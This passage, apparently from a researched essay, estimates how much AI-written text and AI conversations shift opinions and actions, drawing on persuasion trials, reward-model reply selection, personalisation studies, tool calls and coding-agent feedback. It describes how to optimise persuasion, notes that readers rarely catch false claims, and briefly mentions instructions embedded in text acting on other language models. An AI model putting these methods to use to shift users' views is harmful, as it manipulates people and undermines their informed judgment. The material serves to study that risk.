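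For a short political text by a general-purpose model, a reasonable first estimate of the immediate effect on readers is two to six points. That range comes from tests of GPT-3 to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a large persuasion trial of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, but it tested them as chatbots.

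### A shift in the average is not a number of converts

A mean shift of 3 points does not mean that the text converted 3 percent of its readers. The four cases below each have 100 readers and the same mean shift, and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter.

| Where all 100 readers start | What the text does | Mean shift | Change in supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Each reader rises by 3 | 3 | 0 |
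| 48 | Each reader rises by 3 | 3 | +100 |
| 0 | Three readers rise by 100, the rest stay put | 3 | +3 |
| 52 | Half rise by 10, half fall by 4 | 3 | −50 |

In the last case, the policy loses half of its supporters even though the text raises average support. If readers were spread evenly over the scale and all moved up by 3 points, 3 percent would cross the middle. But opinions on a divisive policy may cluster near the ends.

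To count converts, a researcher has to compare the people who switch from opposing a position to supporting it after reading the text with those who switch without reading it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report that 48 percent of people who initially opposed a position supported it after a conversation with an AI system. But that share includes anyone who would have changed their answer anyway, and it leaves out everyone who agreed from the start. The average effect of those conversations in their first study was about 13 points.

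### What the sender can know beforehand

Learning a reader's type before writing can be as useful as learning it from a reply, as in the two-type example. Political campaigns keep databases of voters' ages, parties and addresses, so a generator could receive this information in its prompt and write a different message for each voter.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether GPT-4's political messages persuade more when tailored to the reader. The 8,587 American participants answered questions about ten attributes, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote some of them a message based on up to nine of their true attributes. Others got a message based on false attributes or one written without any personal information, and a control group got no message. The messages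 written without personal information raised agreement by 6.20 points, those based on true attributes by 4.83, and those based on false ones by 3.12. The difference between the untailored and correctly tailored messages was not statistically significant, so tailoring brought no measurable gain and may have done some harm. Giving GPT-4 more attributes didn't make its messages more persuasive.

The results for one issue, support for NATO, suggest why. Messages based on true attributes moved readers by 5.62 points and those based on false ones by 0.96, so the attributes clearly affected how well a message worked. But the general message moved them more than either, by 8.37 points. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument may be much the same for everybody. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have modeled the beliefs of, say, a young Democrat crudely, and so written messages that felt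 like stereotypes.

Teeny and Matz, who study personalised persuasion, objected that GPT-4 had not personalised its messages enough. They also argued that psychological traits would have worked better than basic demographic facts. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first point and added that they had never claimed that personalisation cannot work. They rejected the second because, they argued, party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and campaigns have this information but rarely know a voter's personality.

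The evidence for psychological tailoring includes *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024). In its first study, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for extraverts and one for introverts, and 120 people said which they found more effective. More extraverted people tended to choose the one written for extraverts. The pattern was the same for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. A replication with 471 people found the same pattern, but the associations were weaker. These two studies show that the model could tailor an advertisement to a personality, but they asked people to compare advertisements, and someone can prefer one advertisement to another without wanting the phone any more.

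Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised political messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. For now, an estimate should add nothing for demographic tailoring and treat a gain from psychological tailoring as possible but unproven. Even a small gain could be worthwhile for a sender, because generative AI has made custom messages cheap, as Teeny says in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion*.

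A sender can also ask other people to judge the drafts. Bai and colleagues had participants choose the most persuasive of five machine-written messages, then showed the chosen messages to new readers. The effect was 5.04 points in the smoking trial, compared with 3.62 for unselected messages, and 2.35 compared with 1.81 on assault weapons. The combined advantage was 0.94 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.01 to 1.88, so it may be real but could also be zero.

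### From opinions to acts

A text's effect on opinions is not enough to estimate how many people will act. The clearest evidence comes from conversations, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults, models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second than among people who chatted about something neutral. But the versions of the model that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero.

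One reason is that opinions changed mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already did. In the second experiment, giving information about the issue had one of the largest effects on opinion and the smallest on signing. So if the tenants' association wants signatures, the response of people who already agree with it matters more than the average change in opinion. The figures of 12.8 and 19.7 points would be poor estimates of its email's effect, because these participants were paid to spend several minutes talking to a model.

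Economists often express an effect on acts as a persuasion rate, the share of people who acted because of a message among those who received it and would not otherwise have acted. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric and donations, calculates it as

$$f = \frac{y_t - y_c}{r\,(e_t - e_c)} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}.$$

Here $y_t$ and $y_c$ are the shares who act in the groups with and without the message, and $y_0$ is the share who would act anyway. The term $r\,(e_t - e_c)$ is the share of the first group that the message reached minus the share of the second. Suppose 6 percent of people sign in a town where a fifth of the residents read the appeal, and 5 percent sign in a similar town where nobody read it. The persuasion rate is $0.01 / 0.2 \times 1/0.95$, or about 5.3 percent. The result depends heavily on the estimate of reach. In *Blameocracy*, the same donations imply a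 rate of 0.94 percent if the rhetoric reached everyone it could have reached, and 9.45 percent if it reached a tenth of them.

Phishing messages try to trick the reader into clicking a link or giving up a password. An organisation can measure the response by sending harmless imitations to its own staff and counting the clicks. Every click is an effect of the message, because nobody can click a link in a message that never arrived. Measuring the effect of having a machine write the message requires a comparison with messages written by people. If 10 percent of 1,000 employees would click on a machine-written message and 8 percent on a human-written one, the machine-written message causes 100 clicks, but choosing it over the human-written one adds only 20.

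### Why a low rate can be enough

If one reader in a thousand acts on a text, about a thousand of its million readers will act, though the writer won't learn of any of them. If readers decide independently, the standard deviation is only about 32, so the total will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. Errors don't build up from one reader to the next as they did for the helmsman, because each reader responds to the text separately.

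This precision assumes that the sender knows the rate. Every reader gets the same text, faults included, and if the true rate is one in ten thousand, a million readers yield only about a hundred acts. The trial of model size gives some idea of how much texts differ in their effects, with a standard deviation of 3.42 points between messages, compared with 0.98 between models after accounting for size. So a sender who picks one message at random can't be confident of getting the average effect of 5.77 points. Even without feedback, the sender could send 30 different messages to different groups of readers, and the choice of message would then contribute a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points to the average effect.

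The number of readers is usually the most important thing to estimate. According to the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones. An ordinary text on the front page of a popular site can therefore have more effect than a very persuasive one in a private chat. When it completes a prompt, the generator does not control how many people will read the output. A tenant's letter, for example, has one reader unless somebody publishes it.

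A generator can also reach many people through a tendency that recurs in many texts. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance made writers' political opinions seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. The writers could edit the paragraphs, but did so only 23 percent of the time. Such a tendency can spread even if each paragraph has few readers, because each user passes on a slightly different version of it.

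### Attention, fading and rare reactions

Participants in trials pay more attention than most people who receive an email. Of the 2,096 people who responded to the advertisement for the smoking trial, Bai and colleagues analysed 1,203. They excluded people who failed an attention check, dropped out, or already supported the ban almost completely. Everyone in the final sample had agreed to take part for a fee. The share $a$ in the formula should therefore count only people who really read the text, who are fewer than those who opened the email.

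Most of these trials also rely on self-reports, and participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Bai and colleagues cite research suggesting that this is uncommon in online experiments, but even a sincere change of rating doesn't require the participant to give up money or time, as a donation or a vote would.

In these trials, readers usually give the second rating within minutes of reading. How much of the effect remains later is less certain. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last for up to a week. In the study that compared AI systems with expert persuaders, an effect of 12.9 points straight after the conversation had shrunk to 1.9 points five to ten months later. If the effect of a single text faded at the same rate, an initial 3 points would be less than half a point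 by then. Acts that people carry out at once, such as signing a petition, need no such discount, because the signature remains even if the signer loses interest.

These corrections mostly lower the estimate, but an average can hide rare, strong reactions. If one reader in 10,000 moves by the full 100 points, the mean changes by only 0.01. The most precise of the three trials by Bai and colleagues had a 95 percent confidence interval 1.68 points wide, so it could not have detected such a change. Small samples may miss these readers entirely. If none of 300 participants reacts strongly, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, or 10,000 cases among a million readers. Paid volunteers who pass an attention check may also differ from the people most likely to react strongly, such as someone reading the text alone during a crisis. Finding out how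 often strong reactions occur requires collecting reports from readers after the text is released.

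## How to estimate what a reader's replies add

Suppose the tenants' association replaces its email with a chatbot that argues for the heating law and answers whatever people write back. In the largest trials, conversations changed opinions about 50% more than a single message did, at least immediately afterwards. Feedback contributes only when a reply changes what the generator writes next, so it may not account for all of that difference. A conversation also gives the reader more text, takes up more of their time and makes them put their own view into words, and all of this would happen even if the generator's output did not depend on the replies.

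To separate these contributions, imagine a blind conversation. It has as many turns and as much text as a real one, but nothing the reader writes reaches the generator. If $E_{\text{conv}}$, $E_{\text{blind}}$ and $E_{\text{single}}$ are the average effects of a real conversation, a blind one and a single message, then

$$E_{\text{conv}} - E_{\text{single}} = (E_{\text{conv}} - E_{\text{blind}}) + (E_{\text{blind}} - E_{\text{single}}).$$

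The replies add $E_{\text{conv}} - E_{\text{blind}}$, while the extra text, time and effort add $E_{\text{blind}} - E_{\text{single}}$. A trial that compares conversations with single messages measures only the sum of these two effects, so estimating what the replies add also requires other evidence.

### How much more a conversation does than a message

The largest comparison comes from three experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), which tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The experiments involved 42,357 different UK adults, some of whom took part more than once, bringing the participant count to 76,977.

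As in the single-message trials, participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after an attempt to persuade them. Some had a conversation with a model, which they could end after two turns and had to end after ten. These conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Others read one 200-word message. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved participants by 2.94 points more (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 4.43). With GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.60 (2.55 to 4.65). The published figures for these gains are 41 and 52 percent, although 2.94 is 48 percent of 6.1.

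When the researchers questioned participants in the GPT-4o experiment again a month later, the lead had almost disappeared, as these effects relative to the control group show.

| | Straight afterwards | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| 200-word message | 6.05 points | 3.00 points |
| Conversation | 8.80 points | 3.17 points |

The message kept half of its effect and the conversation kept 36 percent. The later figures are imprecise, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.5 points for the message, so the conversation could still have been a point or two ahead. But its lead shrank by a statistically significant amount. The result also suggests that the effect of a single text can fade more slowly than that of a conversation, which matters when an assessor has to use a decay rate measured in conversations because no other is available.

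If the association cares about opinions straight afterwards, then by these figures the chatbot has the larger total effect as long as it attracts at least roughly two thirds as many people as would read the email. If the vote is a month away, it needs about 95 percent as many. That is hard to achieve, because the conversations took nine minutes and reading the 200-word email takes about one. Outside a paid survey, people may also be less willing to discuss housing law with a machine.

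### Two studies without a clear gain

Argyle and colleagues ran a similar comparison in May 2024 and found no clear advantage for conversation. Their two studies, with 1,862 and 1,819 participants in the United States, covered immigration and the place of teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 tried to change people's minds in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the reader, a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case, or a six-turn motivational interview. Motivational interviewing is a counselling method in which the interviewer helps people find their own reasons to change, without pressing arguments on them.

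All four methods changed attitudes, by roughly 2.5 to 4 points on average, and neither tailoring nor interaction clearly improved on the generic message. The researchers had expected the generic message to change attitudes least and the motivational interview to change them most. This was partly because the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory in psychology, predicts larger and more lasting changes when people think hard about an argument, and having to answer should make them think harder. However, people who have to think about an unwelcome argument may look for objections to it, and the interview was meant to avoid provoking those objections.

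This conflicts less with the *Science* experiments than it seems to. Argyle and colleagues designed their studies to detect differences of 2 points or more. If a message shifts views by 2.5 points and a conversation is 50% more persuasive, the conversation will lead by only 1.25 points, which studies of this size could easily miss. The studies are evidence against a lead of 3 points on these two issues. But immigration and schooling divide Americans sharply, so readers may have been harder to persuade in all four conditions.

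The content of the conversations may also have mattered. Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the main argument of each text in one sentence and compared the summaries. The arguments were much the same whether GPT-4 had delivered them in one message or over six turns. One-sentence summaries can't show how many facts a text contained, but if the conversations mostly repeated the single message's argument at greater length, the extra turns gave readers little new information.

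The motivational interviews are harder to interpret. GPT-4 gave no new information or arguments in them, and only asked about and responded to what people said, yet they were about as persuasive as a message full of arguments. GPT-4 may have used the replies well, for instance by picking up a doubt the person had mentioned. But people may also have persuaded themselves while answering, in which case a fixed list of good questions would have worked too.

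### How much of the gain could come from more text

In the contest between AI systems and expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI limited to human reply length and speed. Without those limits, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while elite competitive debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. One of the unrestricted AI's replies is longer than the entire 200-word message, and its six turns in a typical conversation total nearly 1,800 words.

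The limited AI aimed for 51 words and 92 seconds. The researchers compared it with 43 of the debaters, who had since received eight hours of coaching. The unlimited AI beat these debaters by 4.1 points, while the limited one matched them, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Compared directly, the unlimited AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the limited one. Their conversations lasted 6.5 and 6.4 turns, so both versions received about the same number of replies, and extra feedback is unlikely to explain the difference. The experiment changed message length and speed together, so the advantage probably came from longer messages, faster ones or both.

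The replies may still have added something, because the limited AI could read them too. It moved opinions by nearly 10 points with about 350 words in total, while the 200-word messages in the *Science* experiments moved them by only 6 or 7. But the two projects used different models and issues, and the debaters could choose the policy positions they expected to argue best. The gap of about 3 points may come from any of these differences.

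Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from making more checkable factual claims. The unlimited AI made about 37 per conversation and the limited one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in effect. The participants' ratings fit this explanation. Limiting the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, but lowered their sense of being understood by 6.8.

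The researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, so part of the apparent effect may come from something else that varies with it. They also leave open why claims would matter. Each one may add a little, or a long list may make the case look strong. More claims may also raise the chance of including the one argument that a particular reader will accept. In that case the AI is acting like the sender in the two-type example, who sent both messages because it didn't know the reader's type. A long one-way text could do the same, if people read all of it.

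A rough calculation suggests that claims are not the whole explanation. When the researchers compared different prompts in the *Science* experiments, each additional claim was associated with a rise of 0.30 points in persuasion. At that rate, GPT-4o would have needed about ten more claims in a conversation than in a message to gain 2.94 points, but the average conversation in those experiments contained only 5.6 claims in total. The rate is uncertain, though, and GPT-4o may have made more claims than the average model.

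The second calculation concerns the debaters. Coaching increased their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies that they then made between four and five. They were still as persuasive as the limited AI, which made 12. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the limited AI in their statistical model, people did 1.4 points better than their number of claims predicted, though the interval ran from −0.1 to 3.0. The debaters may have made better use of what the other person wrote, but they may also have chosen stronger claims or sounded more human, and the data can't separate these possibilities.

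### Choosing each reply by its predicted effect

A generator that can read replies may still use them poorly. One method in the *Science* experiments used them deliberately, with a reward model, which is a second model that scores possible outputs. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o for this role on 56,283 conversations for which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved. It predicted the change in belief from the conversation so far and a possible next message. At every turn the generator wrote at least 12 candidate messages, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted change.

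If $h_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$, including the reader's latest message, $c_1, \dots, c_k$ are the candidates and $\hat{B}$ is the predicted change in belief, the reply is

$$r_t = \underset{c \in \{c_1,\dots,c_k\}}{\arg\max}\; \hat{B}(h_t, c).$$

This is a closed-loop controller. The reader's last message depends partly on what the generator wrote before, and it affects which candidate the software sends next because it is part of $h_t$. If a reader objects that landlords will raise rents, a reply about rents may now score higher than one about children's health. Because the reader gives the second rating only after the conversation, the controller has to infer the reader's opinion from the messages, whereas the helmsman in the earlier example could see the boat's position.

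The gains depended on which model wrote the candidates. For two open-source versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, the reward model added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. It raised the smaller model's effect from roughly 6 points to 9, about the level of a much larger commercial model. Training the Llama models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which their developers had already trained extensively, the reward model added 0.63 points on average to an effect of 9.8.

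The researchers suggest that the commercial models gained less because their candidates resembled one another. A simplified calculation shows how this would work. Suppose the true effects of the candidates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the predictions correlate with them by $\rho$. Picking the candidate with the best prediction then improves on a random pick by

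$$\rho\,\sigma\,m_k$$

on average, where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 12 candidates $m_k$ is about 1.63, and for the 20 candidates in the third experiment it is about 1.87. Those eight extra candidates increase the gain by only 15 percent, whereas halving the variety among the candidates halves it.

None of these gains measures what the replies add, because the models without a reward model also read every reply. The comparison shows the effect of better selection when replies are available. Selection can help without any replies, as it seemed to when Bai and colleagues had people choose the best of five drafts. Measuring how much the reward model gains from replies would require hiding them from it and having it score the candidates using only the generator's side of the conversation. If the gain were still 2.32 points, the reward model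 would have been picking texts that persuade readers in general.

Judging by the claim counts, the reward model seems to have done more than choose longer lists of facts. It increased the Llama models' claims by 1.15 per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim explains only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points.

### What a generator can learn from a reply

The experiments on personalisation indirectly test how much replies can reveal, because they gave models information about the reader before the conversation began. In the first of the *Science* experiments, the prompt for some conversations contained the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it, which is much the same information as a first reply might contain. Later experiments added age, political party and other personal details, and used them in training the generator or the reward model.

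Across all methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5. No single method added more than 1 point. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues take this as evidence that people differ only a little in which messages persuade them. If so, replies cannot help much either, as in the two-type example when both types respond alike.

The comparison probably understates the value of the information, though, because a model that started out knowing nothing about the participant could learn a good deal from the first two or three replies. Personalisation therefore gave only a head start. The same facts might help more in a single message, where the model has no replies to learn from, but the trials of tailored political messages found no clear gain.

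The strategies that rely most on replies did not do well. The *Science* experiments randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. One described deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views and listens to them before arguing. It was significantly less persuasive than the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The most successful prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence and raised the effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points. A generator could follow that prompt in a single text.

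The results for human persuaders make it less likely that the explanation is simply that models are bad at listening or that people don't feel listened to by a machine. The human persuaders in the later contest said that in 71 percent of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and reflective listening than on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found these conversations no more persuasive than the ones led by information. They also cite a study in which high-quality, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

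Some information doesn't appear in replies. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If the chatbot gives a wrong figure for heating costs, the reader will probably not object, and nothing in the reply will prompt the chatbot to correct it.

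Replies also don't show how far an opinion has moved. A polite "good point" may come from someone whose rating has risen by 20 points or by none. The debaters in the contest read every reply, but until the coaching they had no information about their effect on anyone's opinion. The coaching tool then showed them their old transcripts with the measured change for each conversation. It also let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Even with this detailed feedback, they improved at most modestly within eight hours, although a model that trains on thousands of scored conversations may learn more.

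### Donations, and what remains after some months

Replies might be more useful when the aim is to get the reader to do something. For example, a fundraiser who hears "I can't afford it" can ask for a smaller sum. In the last study of the contest, 2,888 people talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for years, but they had to type in a chat window and could not paste in prepared text.

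Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the neutral chat, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. Claude's lead of 14.7 pence came partly from more people giving, with a share of donors 6 percentage points higher than the canvassers', and partly from donors giving more. Claude was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve in practice, which a leaflet can also do. The study did not test whether a written appeal with the same facts would have raised as much. The result is therefore a good estimate of what a conversation can bring about under these conditions, but it gives little indication of how much of the effect depends on the donor's replies.

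About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and could no longer detect that either Claude or the canvassers affected how much people donated. The effects on opinion in the earlier studies lasted somewhat better. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI still had a small effect, but the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from more than 5 points to 1.5. The follow-up did not include people who had read a single message, so the only direct evidence on whether conversation keeps its advantage over a single message is the one-month result, which showed that the advantage had nearly vanished.

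Further conversations might restore the effect or build on it, but so might a new leaflet every week. A chatbot that people consult weekly has an advantage over the leaflets only if its later messages take account of what the person said earlier.

### A test that separates replies from length

None of these studies included the blind conversation. The 200-word message differed from a conversation in length as well as in feedback. The limited and unlimited AIs differed in length and speed but not in feedback. Comparing long conversations with short ones would not help, because participants chose when to stop, and those who stayed longer may have been more open to persuasion from the start.

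A direct test would pair two readers who begin with similar opinions on the same issue. One reader, Anna, has an ordinary conversation with the generator. The other, Ben, also writes a reply at every turn, but he receives the messages that the generator wrote to Anna. Experimenters call this a yoked control. Both readers see the same text at the same pace and put their views into words, but only Anna's replies influence what the generator writes. The average difference between readers like Anna and readers like Ben estimates $E_{\text{conv}} - E_{\text{blind}}$.

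This design can exaggerate the value of replies. If Anna asks what the law would cost and Ben asks whether it covers boilers, Ben gets the answer about costs. He may conclude that nobody is listening and lose interest. A sensible writer who expected no replies would avoid this problem by not pretending to answer one.

A third group could correct for this. The generator, told that it will see no replies, would write them a series of messages in advance, matching the conversations in total length and number of claims. The readers would write down their thoughts between messages. The difference in effect between the conversations and this series is what replies add to a competent open-loop plan. The difference between the series and a 200-word message is what the extra text and effort add. A fourth group could read the series without writing anything, to show how much the readers' own writing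 contributes.

Such a trial would have to be large. The comparison between conversations and messages with GPT-4.5 involved about 3,550 people and had a standard error of 0.54 points. To detect a 1-point difference four times out of five, a trial would need a standard error of about 0.36 points. That would take roughly 8,000 people per comparison if the groups keep the same proportions, or fewer if they are equal in size.

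A cheaper check, which needs no participants, is to take a finished conversation, replace the reader's messages with those of somebody else who discussed the same issue, and have the generator write its side again. If it makes nearly the same points in the same order, the replies were not affecting the argument and can't have made the text much more persuasive that way. If its points change a lot, the replies had some influence, but only a trial can show whether this made the text more persuasive.

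### Putting a number on the replies

For opinions measured straight after a conversation, replies probably add between 0 and 3.6 points. The upper figure is the full advantage of conversations over 200-word messages with GPT-4.5. It is a maximum only if the additional text and effort do no harm, which seems likely given how much the AI gained from longer messages in the contest. The low value of personalisation and the failure of deep canvassing both suggest a figure in the lower half of the range. For opinions a month later, the best single estimate of the full advantage of conversation is about 0.2 points, so replies probably add little, though the data allow for a larger effect.

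This range applies to attempts to move strangers towards a fixed position on a public issue, where the best arguments seem to be similar for everyone. Replies can add far more when success depends on a fact that only the reader knows. Suppose the tenant asks how to get the boiler working again, and there are five possible faults. A single text can list all five remedies, which may be enough if trying the wrong one takes only a few minutes. But if one remedy is to relight the burner and one of the faults is a gas leak, any recommendation should depend on whether the tenant can smell gas. The generator can output that question and wait for a reply, or include instructions for either answer in a single text.

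## How to estimate what one text does to software, and what returned output adds

Suppose the tenant asks the generator for a short program that reads a room thermometer's log each morning and emails the landlord if the flat has been below 16 degrees. A computer runs the program without any need for persuasion. The program either works or doesn't, so there is no average shift of a few points to estimate. If it fails on the tenant's computer, it will probably fail on every computer set up the same way.

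In many products, the generator writes a tool call instead of a whole program. A tool call is a structured request that names an operation and gives its details, such as sending an email with a given address and message. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Function calling*, describes five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns a call, and the application runs it. The application then passes the output to the model in a second request, and the model writes an answer or another call. The email is sent at the third step, when the application runs the call. If the application stopped there, it would have acted on a single text, and the model would not receive the output as feedback.

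Text can also act on other language models that read it, for example when it contains instructions that they follow.

### Permissions, checks and guesses

The permissions of the program that runs the text limit what the text can do. If the tenant runs the thermometer program from an account that can't delete files, no version of the program can delete them, barring a security flaw. In a release note, OpenAI (2026) states that queries from ChatGPT's business-data plugin use the existing permissions of the connected account. The same text can therefore reach more data from an administrator's account than from a trainee's. An assessor can list these permissions without knowing anything about the model, but nobody can list everything a persuasive text might get a reader to do.

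Many applications also check a call before they run it. OpenAI's strict mode forces calls to match a declared format, and a developer can restrict the model to some of the available tools. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in details that their software already has. If the software supplies the order number for a refund, for instance, the model can't refund the wrong order. But a format check doesn't establish whether the customer deserves the refund. Some applications ask a person to approve each call, so the effect depends partly on how well the text persuades that person.

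The writer also has to guess the environment correctly. The tenant's program relies on the name of the log file, the order of its columns and the settings of the mail server. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, describe coding systems that tried to run tests on machines where nobody had installed the software that the tests needed, and the attempts failed. If a program relies on $n$ independent guesses, each right with probability $g$, all of them are right with probability $g^n$. Twenty guesses that are each 95 percent likely to be right give only 36 percent. Let $c$ be the probability that the checks let the text through, and $v$ the effect if it works as intended. Then

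$$\text{expected intended effect} = c \times g^n \times v.$$

A program based on a wrong guess may also do something nobody intended, such as overwriting an existing file with the same name. The assessor should therefore consider the worst effect the permissions allow as well as the intended one.

### One attempt, many attempts and revised attempts

Suppose a single attempt at a program works with probability $p$. If the generator makes $k$ independent attempts from the same prompt, the probability that at least one works is

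$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 20$, this is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88 percent.

The generator can instead revise one program after seeing the result of running it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) distinguishes revisions made with a test result from those made without one. They differ as follows, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_k$ is the $k$th attempt and $R(y_{k-1})$ is the result of running the previous attempt.

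| Arrangement | What attempt $k$ depends on |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts | $x$ |
| Revision by rereading | $x,\; y_{k-1}$ |
| Revision after feedback | $x,\; y_{k-1},\; R(y_{k-1})$ |

Revising an answer by rereading it can be worse than starting again. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent attempts did better than successive ones. For successive attempts, simply asking the models to answer again worked better than asking them to find and fix problems. Some Qwen3 models became less accurate as they made more successive attempts.

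The formula for independent attempts overestimates success when tasks differ in difficulty. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model tried to fix the bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software. It solved 15.9 percent of them with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. If the model had a 15.9 percent chance on every bug, 20 attempts would have solved 97 percent, so it must have had almost no chance on many of them. For example, if half the tasks have $p = 0.2$ and the other half have $p = 0$, the average is still 0.1, but 20 attempts solve only 49 percent of the tasks.

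A shared wrong guess has the same effect. If the thermometer records Fahrenheit and the generator assumes Celsius in all 20 programs, none of them will work. A reading of 50 on a cold morning is above 16, so the landlord never gets an email. Feedback is most valuable here, because one line of the log would reveal the mistake. Checking for error messages might not, since the programs run without any.

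### Choosing among blind attempts

Someone still has to find a working program among the 20. A program picked at random works only 10 percent of the time, as before, while a checker that runs each program and keeps one that works succeeds 88 percent of the time. The generator never receives the results, but they determine which program the tenant uses. The whole arrangement is therefore a closed loop with the checker as its sensor, even though none of the 20 transcripts contains any feedback. If developers then train the model on the programs that passed, the results also affect its weights, through a slower loop.

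The checker has to be accurate. Suppose it accepts every working program but also 5 percent of the faulty ones, and the tenant uses the first program it accepts. The chance of success falls from 88 to 66 percent. For a harder task with $p = 0.01$, about five out of six accepted programs would be faulty.

The attempts must also be harmless. If 20 draft programs each email the landlord during testing, he gets 20 emails. Testing them against a dummy mailbox avoids this, but some actions can't be tested on a safe copy.

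*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared one long attempt with several shorter ones at the same total cost. Separate attempts helped most with medical and expert-knowledge questions answered without tools, and least with tasks such as software engineering, where the model works in an environment that keeps its state. One likely reason is that the model learns about the files and its past errors during a long attempt, but has to rediscover them in each new one.

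They also varied what the models learned after submitting an answer. In one condition, the models learned only that the answer had been saved, while in the other they learned whether it was correct or, in the medical tests, received a score. Being able to submit more than once improved results on every benchmark. Learning whether an answer was correct mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many academic fields, and on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of demanding software repairs. In the repair tasks the models could run code in both conditions, so they evidently learned something from the verdict that they couldn't learn from their own tests.

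### What test results add for coding systems

Lin and colleagues analysed 7,745 public records of coding systems repairing bugs and found that the systems ran tests 8.8 times per task on average. To measure how much this helped, they gave three systems 200 SWE-bench tasks with different limits on running code. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 63 percent of the bugs when it could not run the projects' code and 64 percent when it could. Across the two commercial systems, running code raised the repair rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Claude Code also used less than half as many tokens and took about half as long when it could not run the code.

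The restricted systems could still search and read all the files. This gave the model a great deal of information before it acted, but it isn't feedback by the first section's test, because the original code would be the same whatever the model had written. The restricted systems edited at least one of the right files in over 95 percent of cases, and the commercial ones finished 54 to 66 percent of cases with a single edit. This suggests that a well-informed plan can do nearly as well as a revised one on these bugs, though a gain of a few points from revising might not show up in a trial of 200 tasks.

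The models may also have seen some of the repairs during training. Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose training data ended before SWE-bench Verified appeared. It repaired 10 percent of the bugs in both conditions. This supports the main finding only weakly, because a model that fails nine times in ten may be unable to use the feedback.

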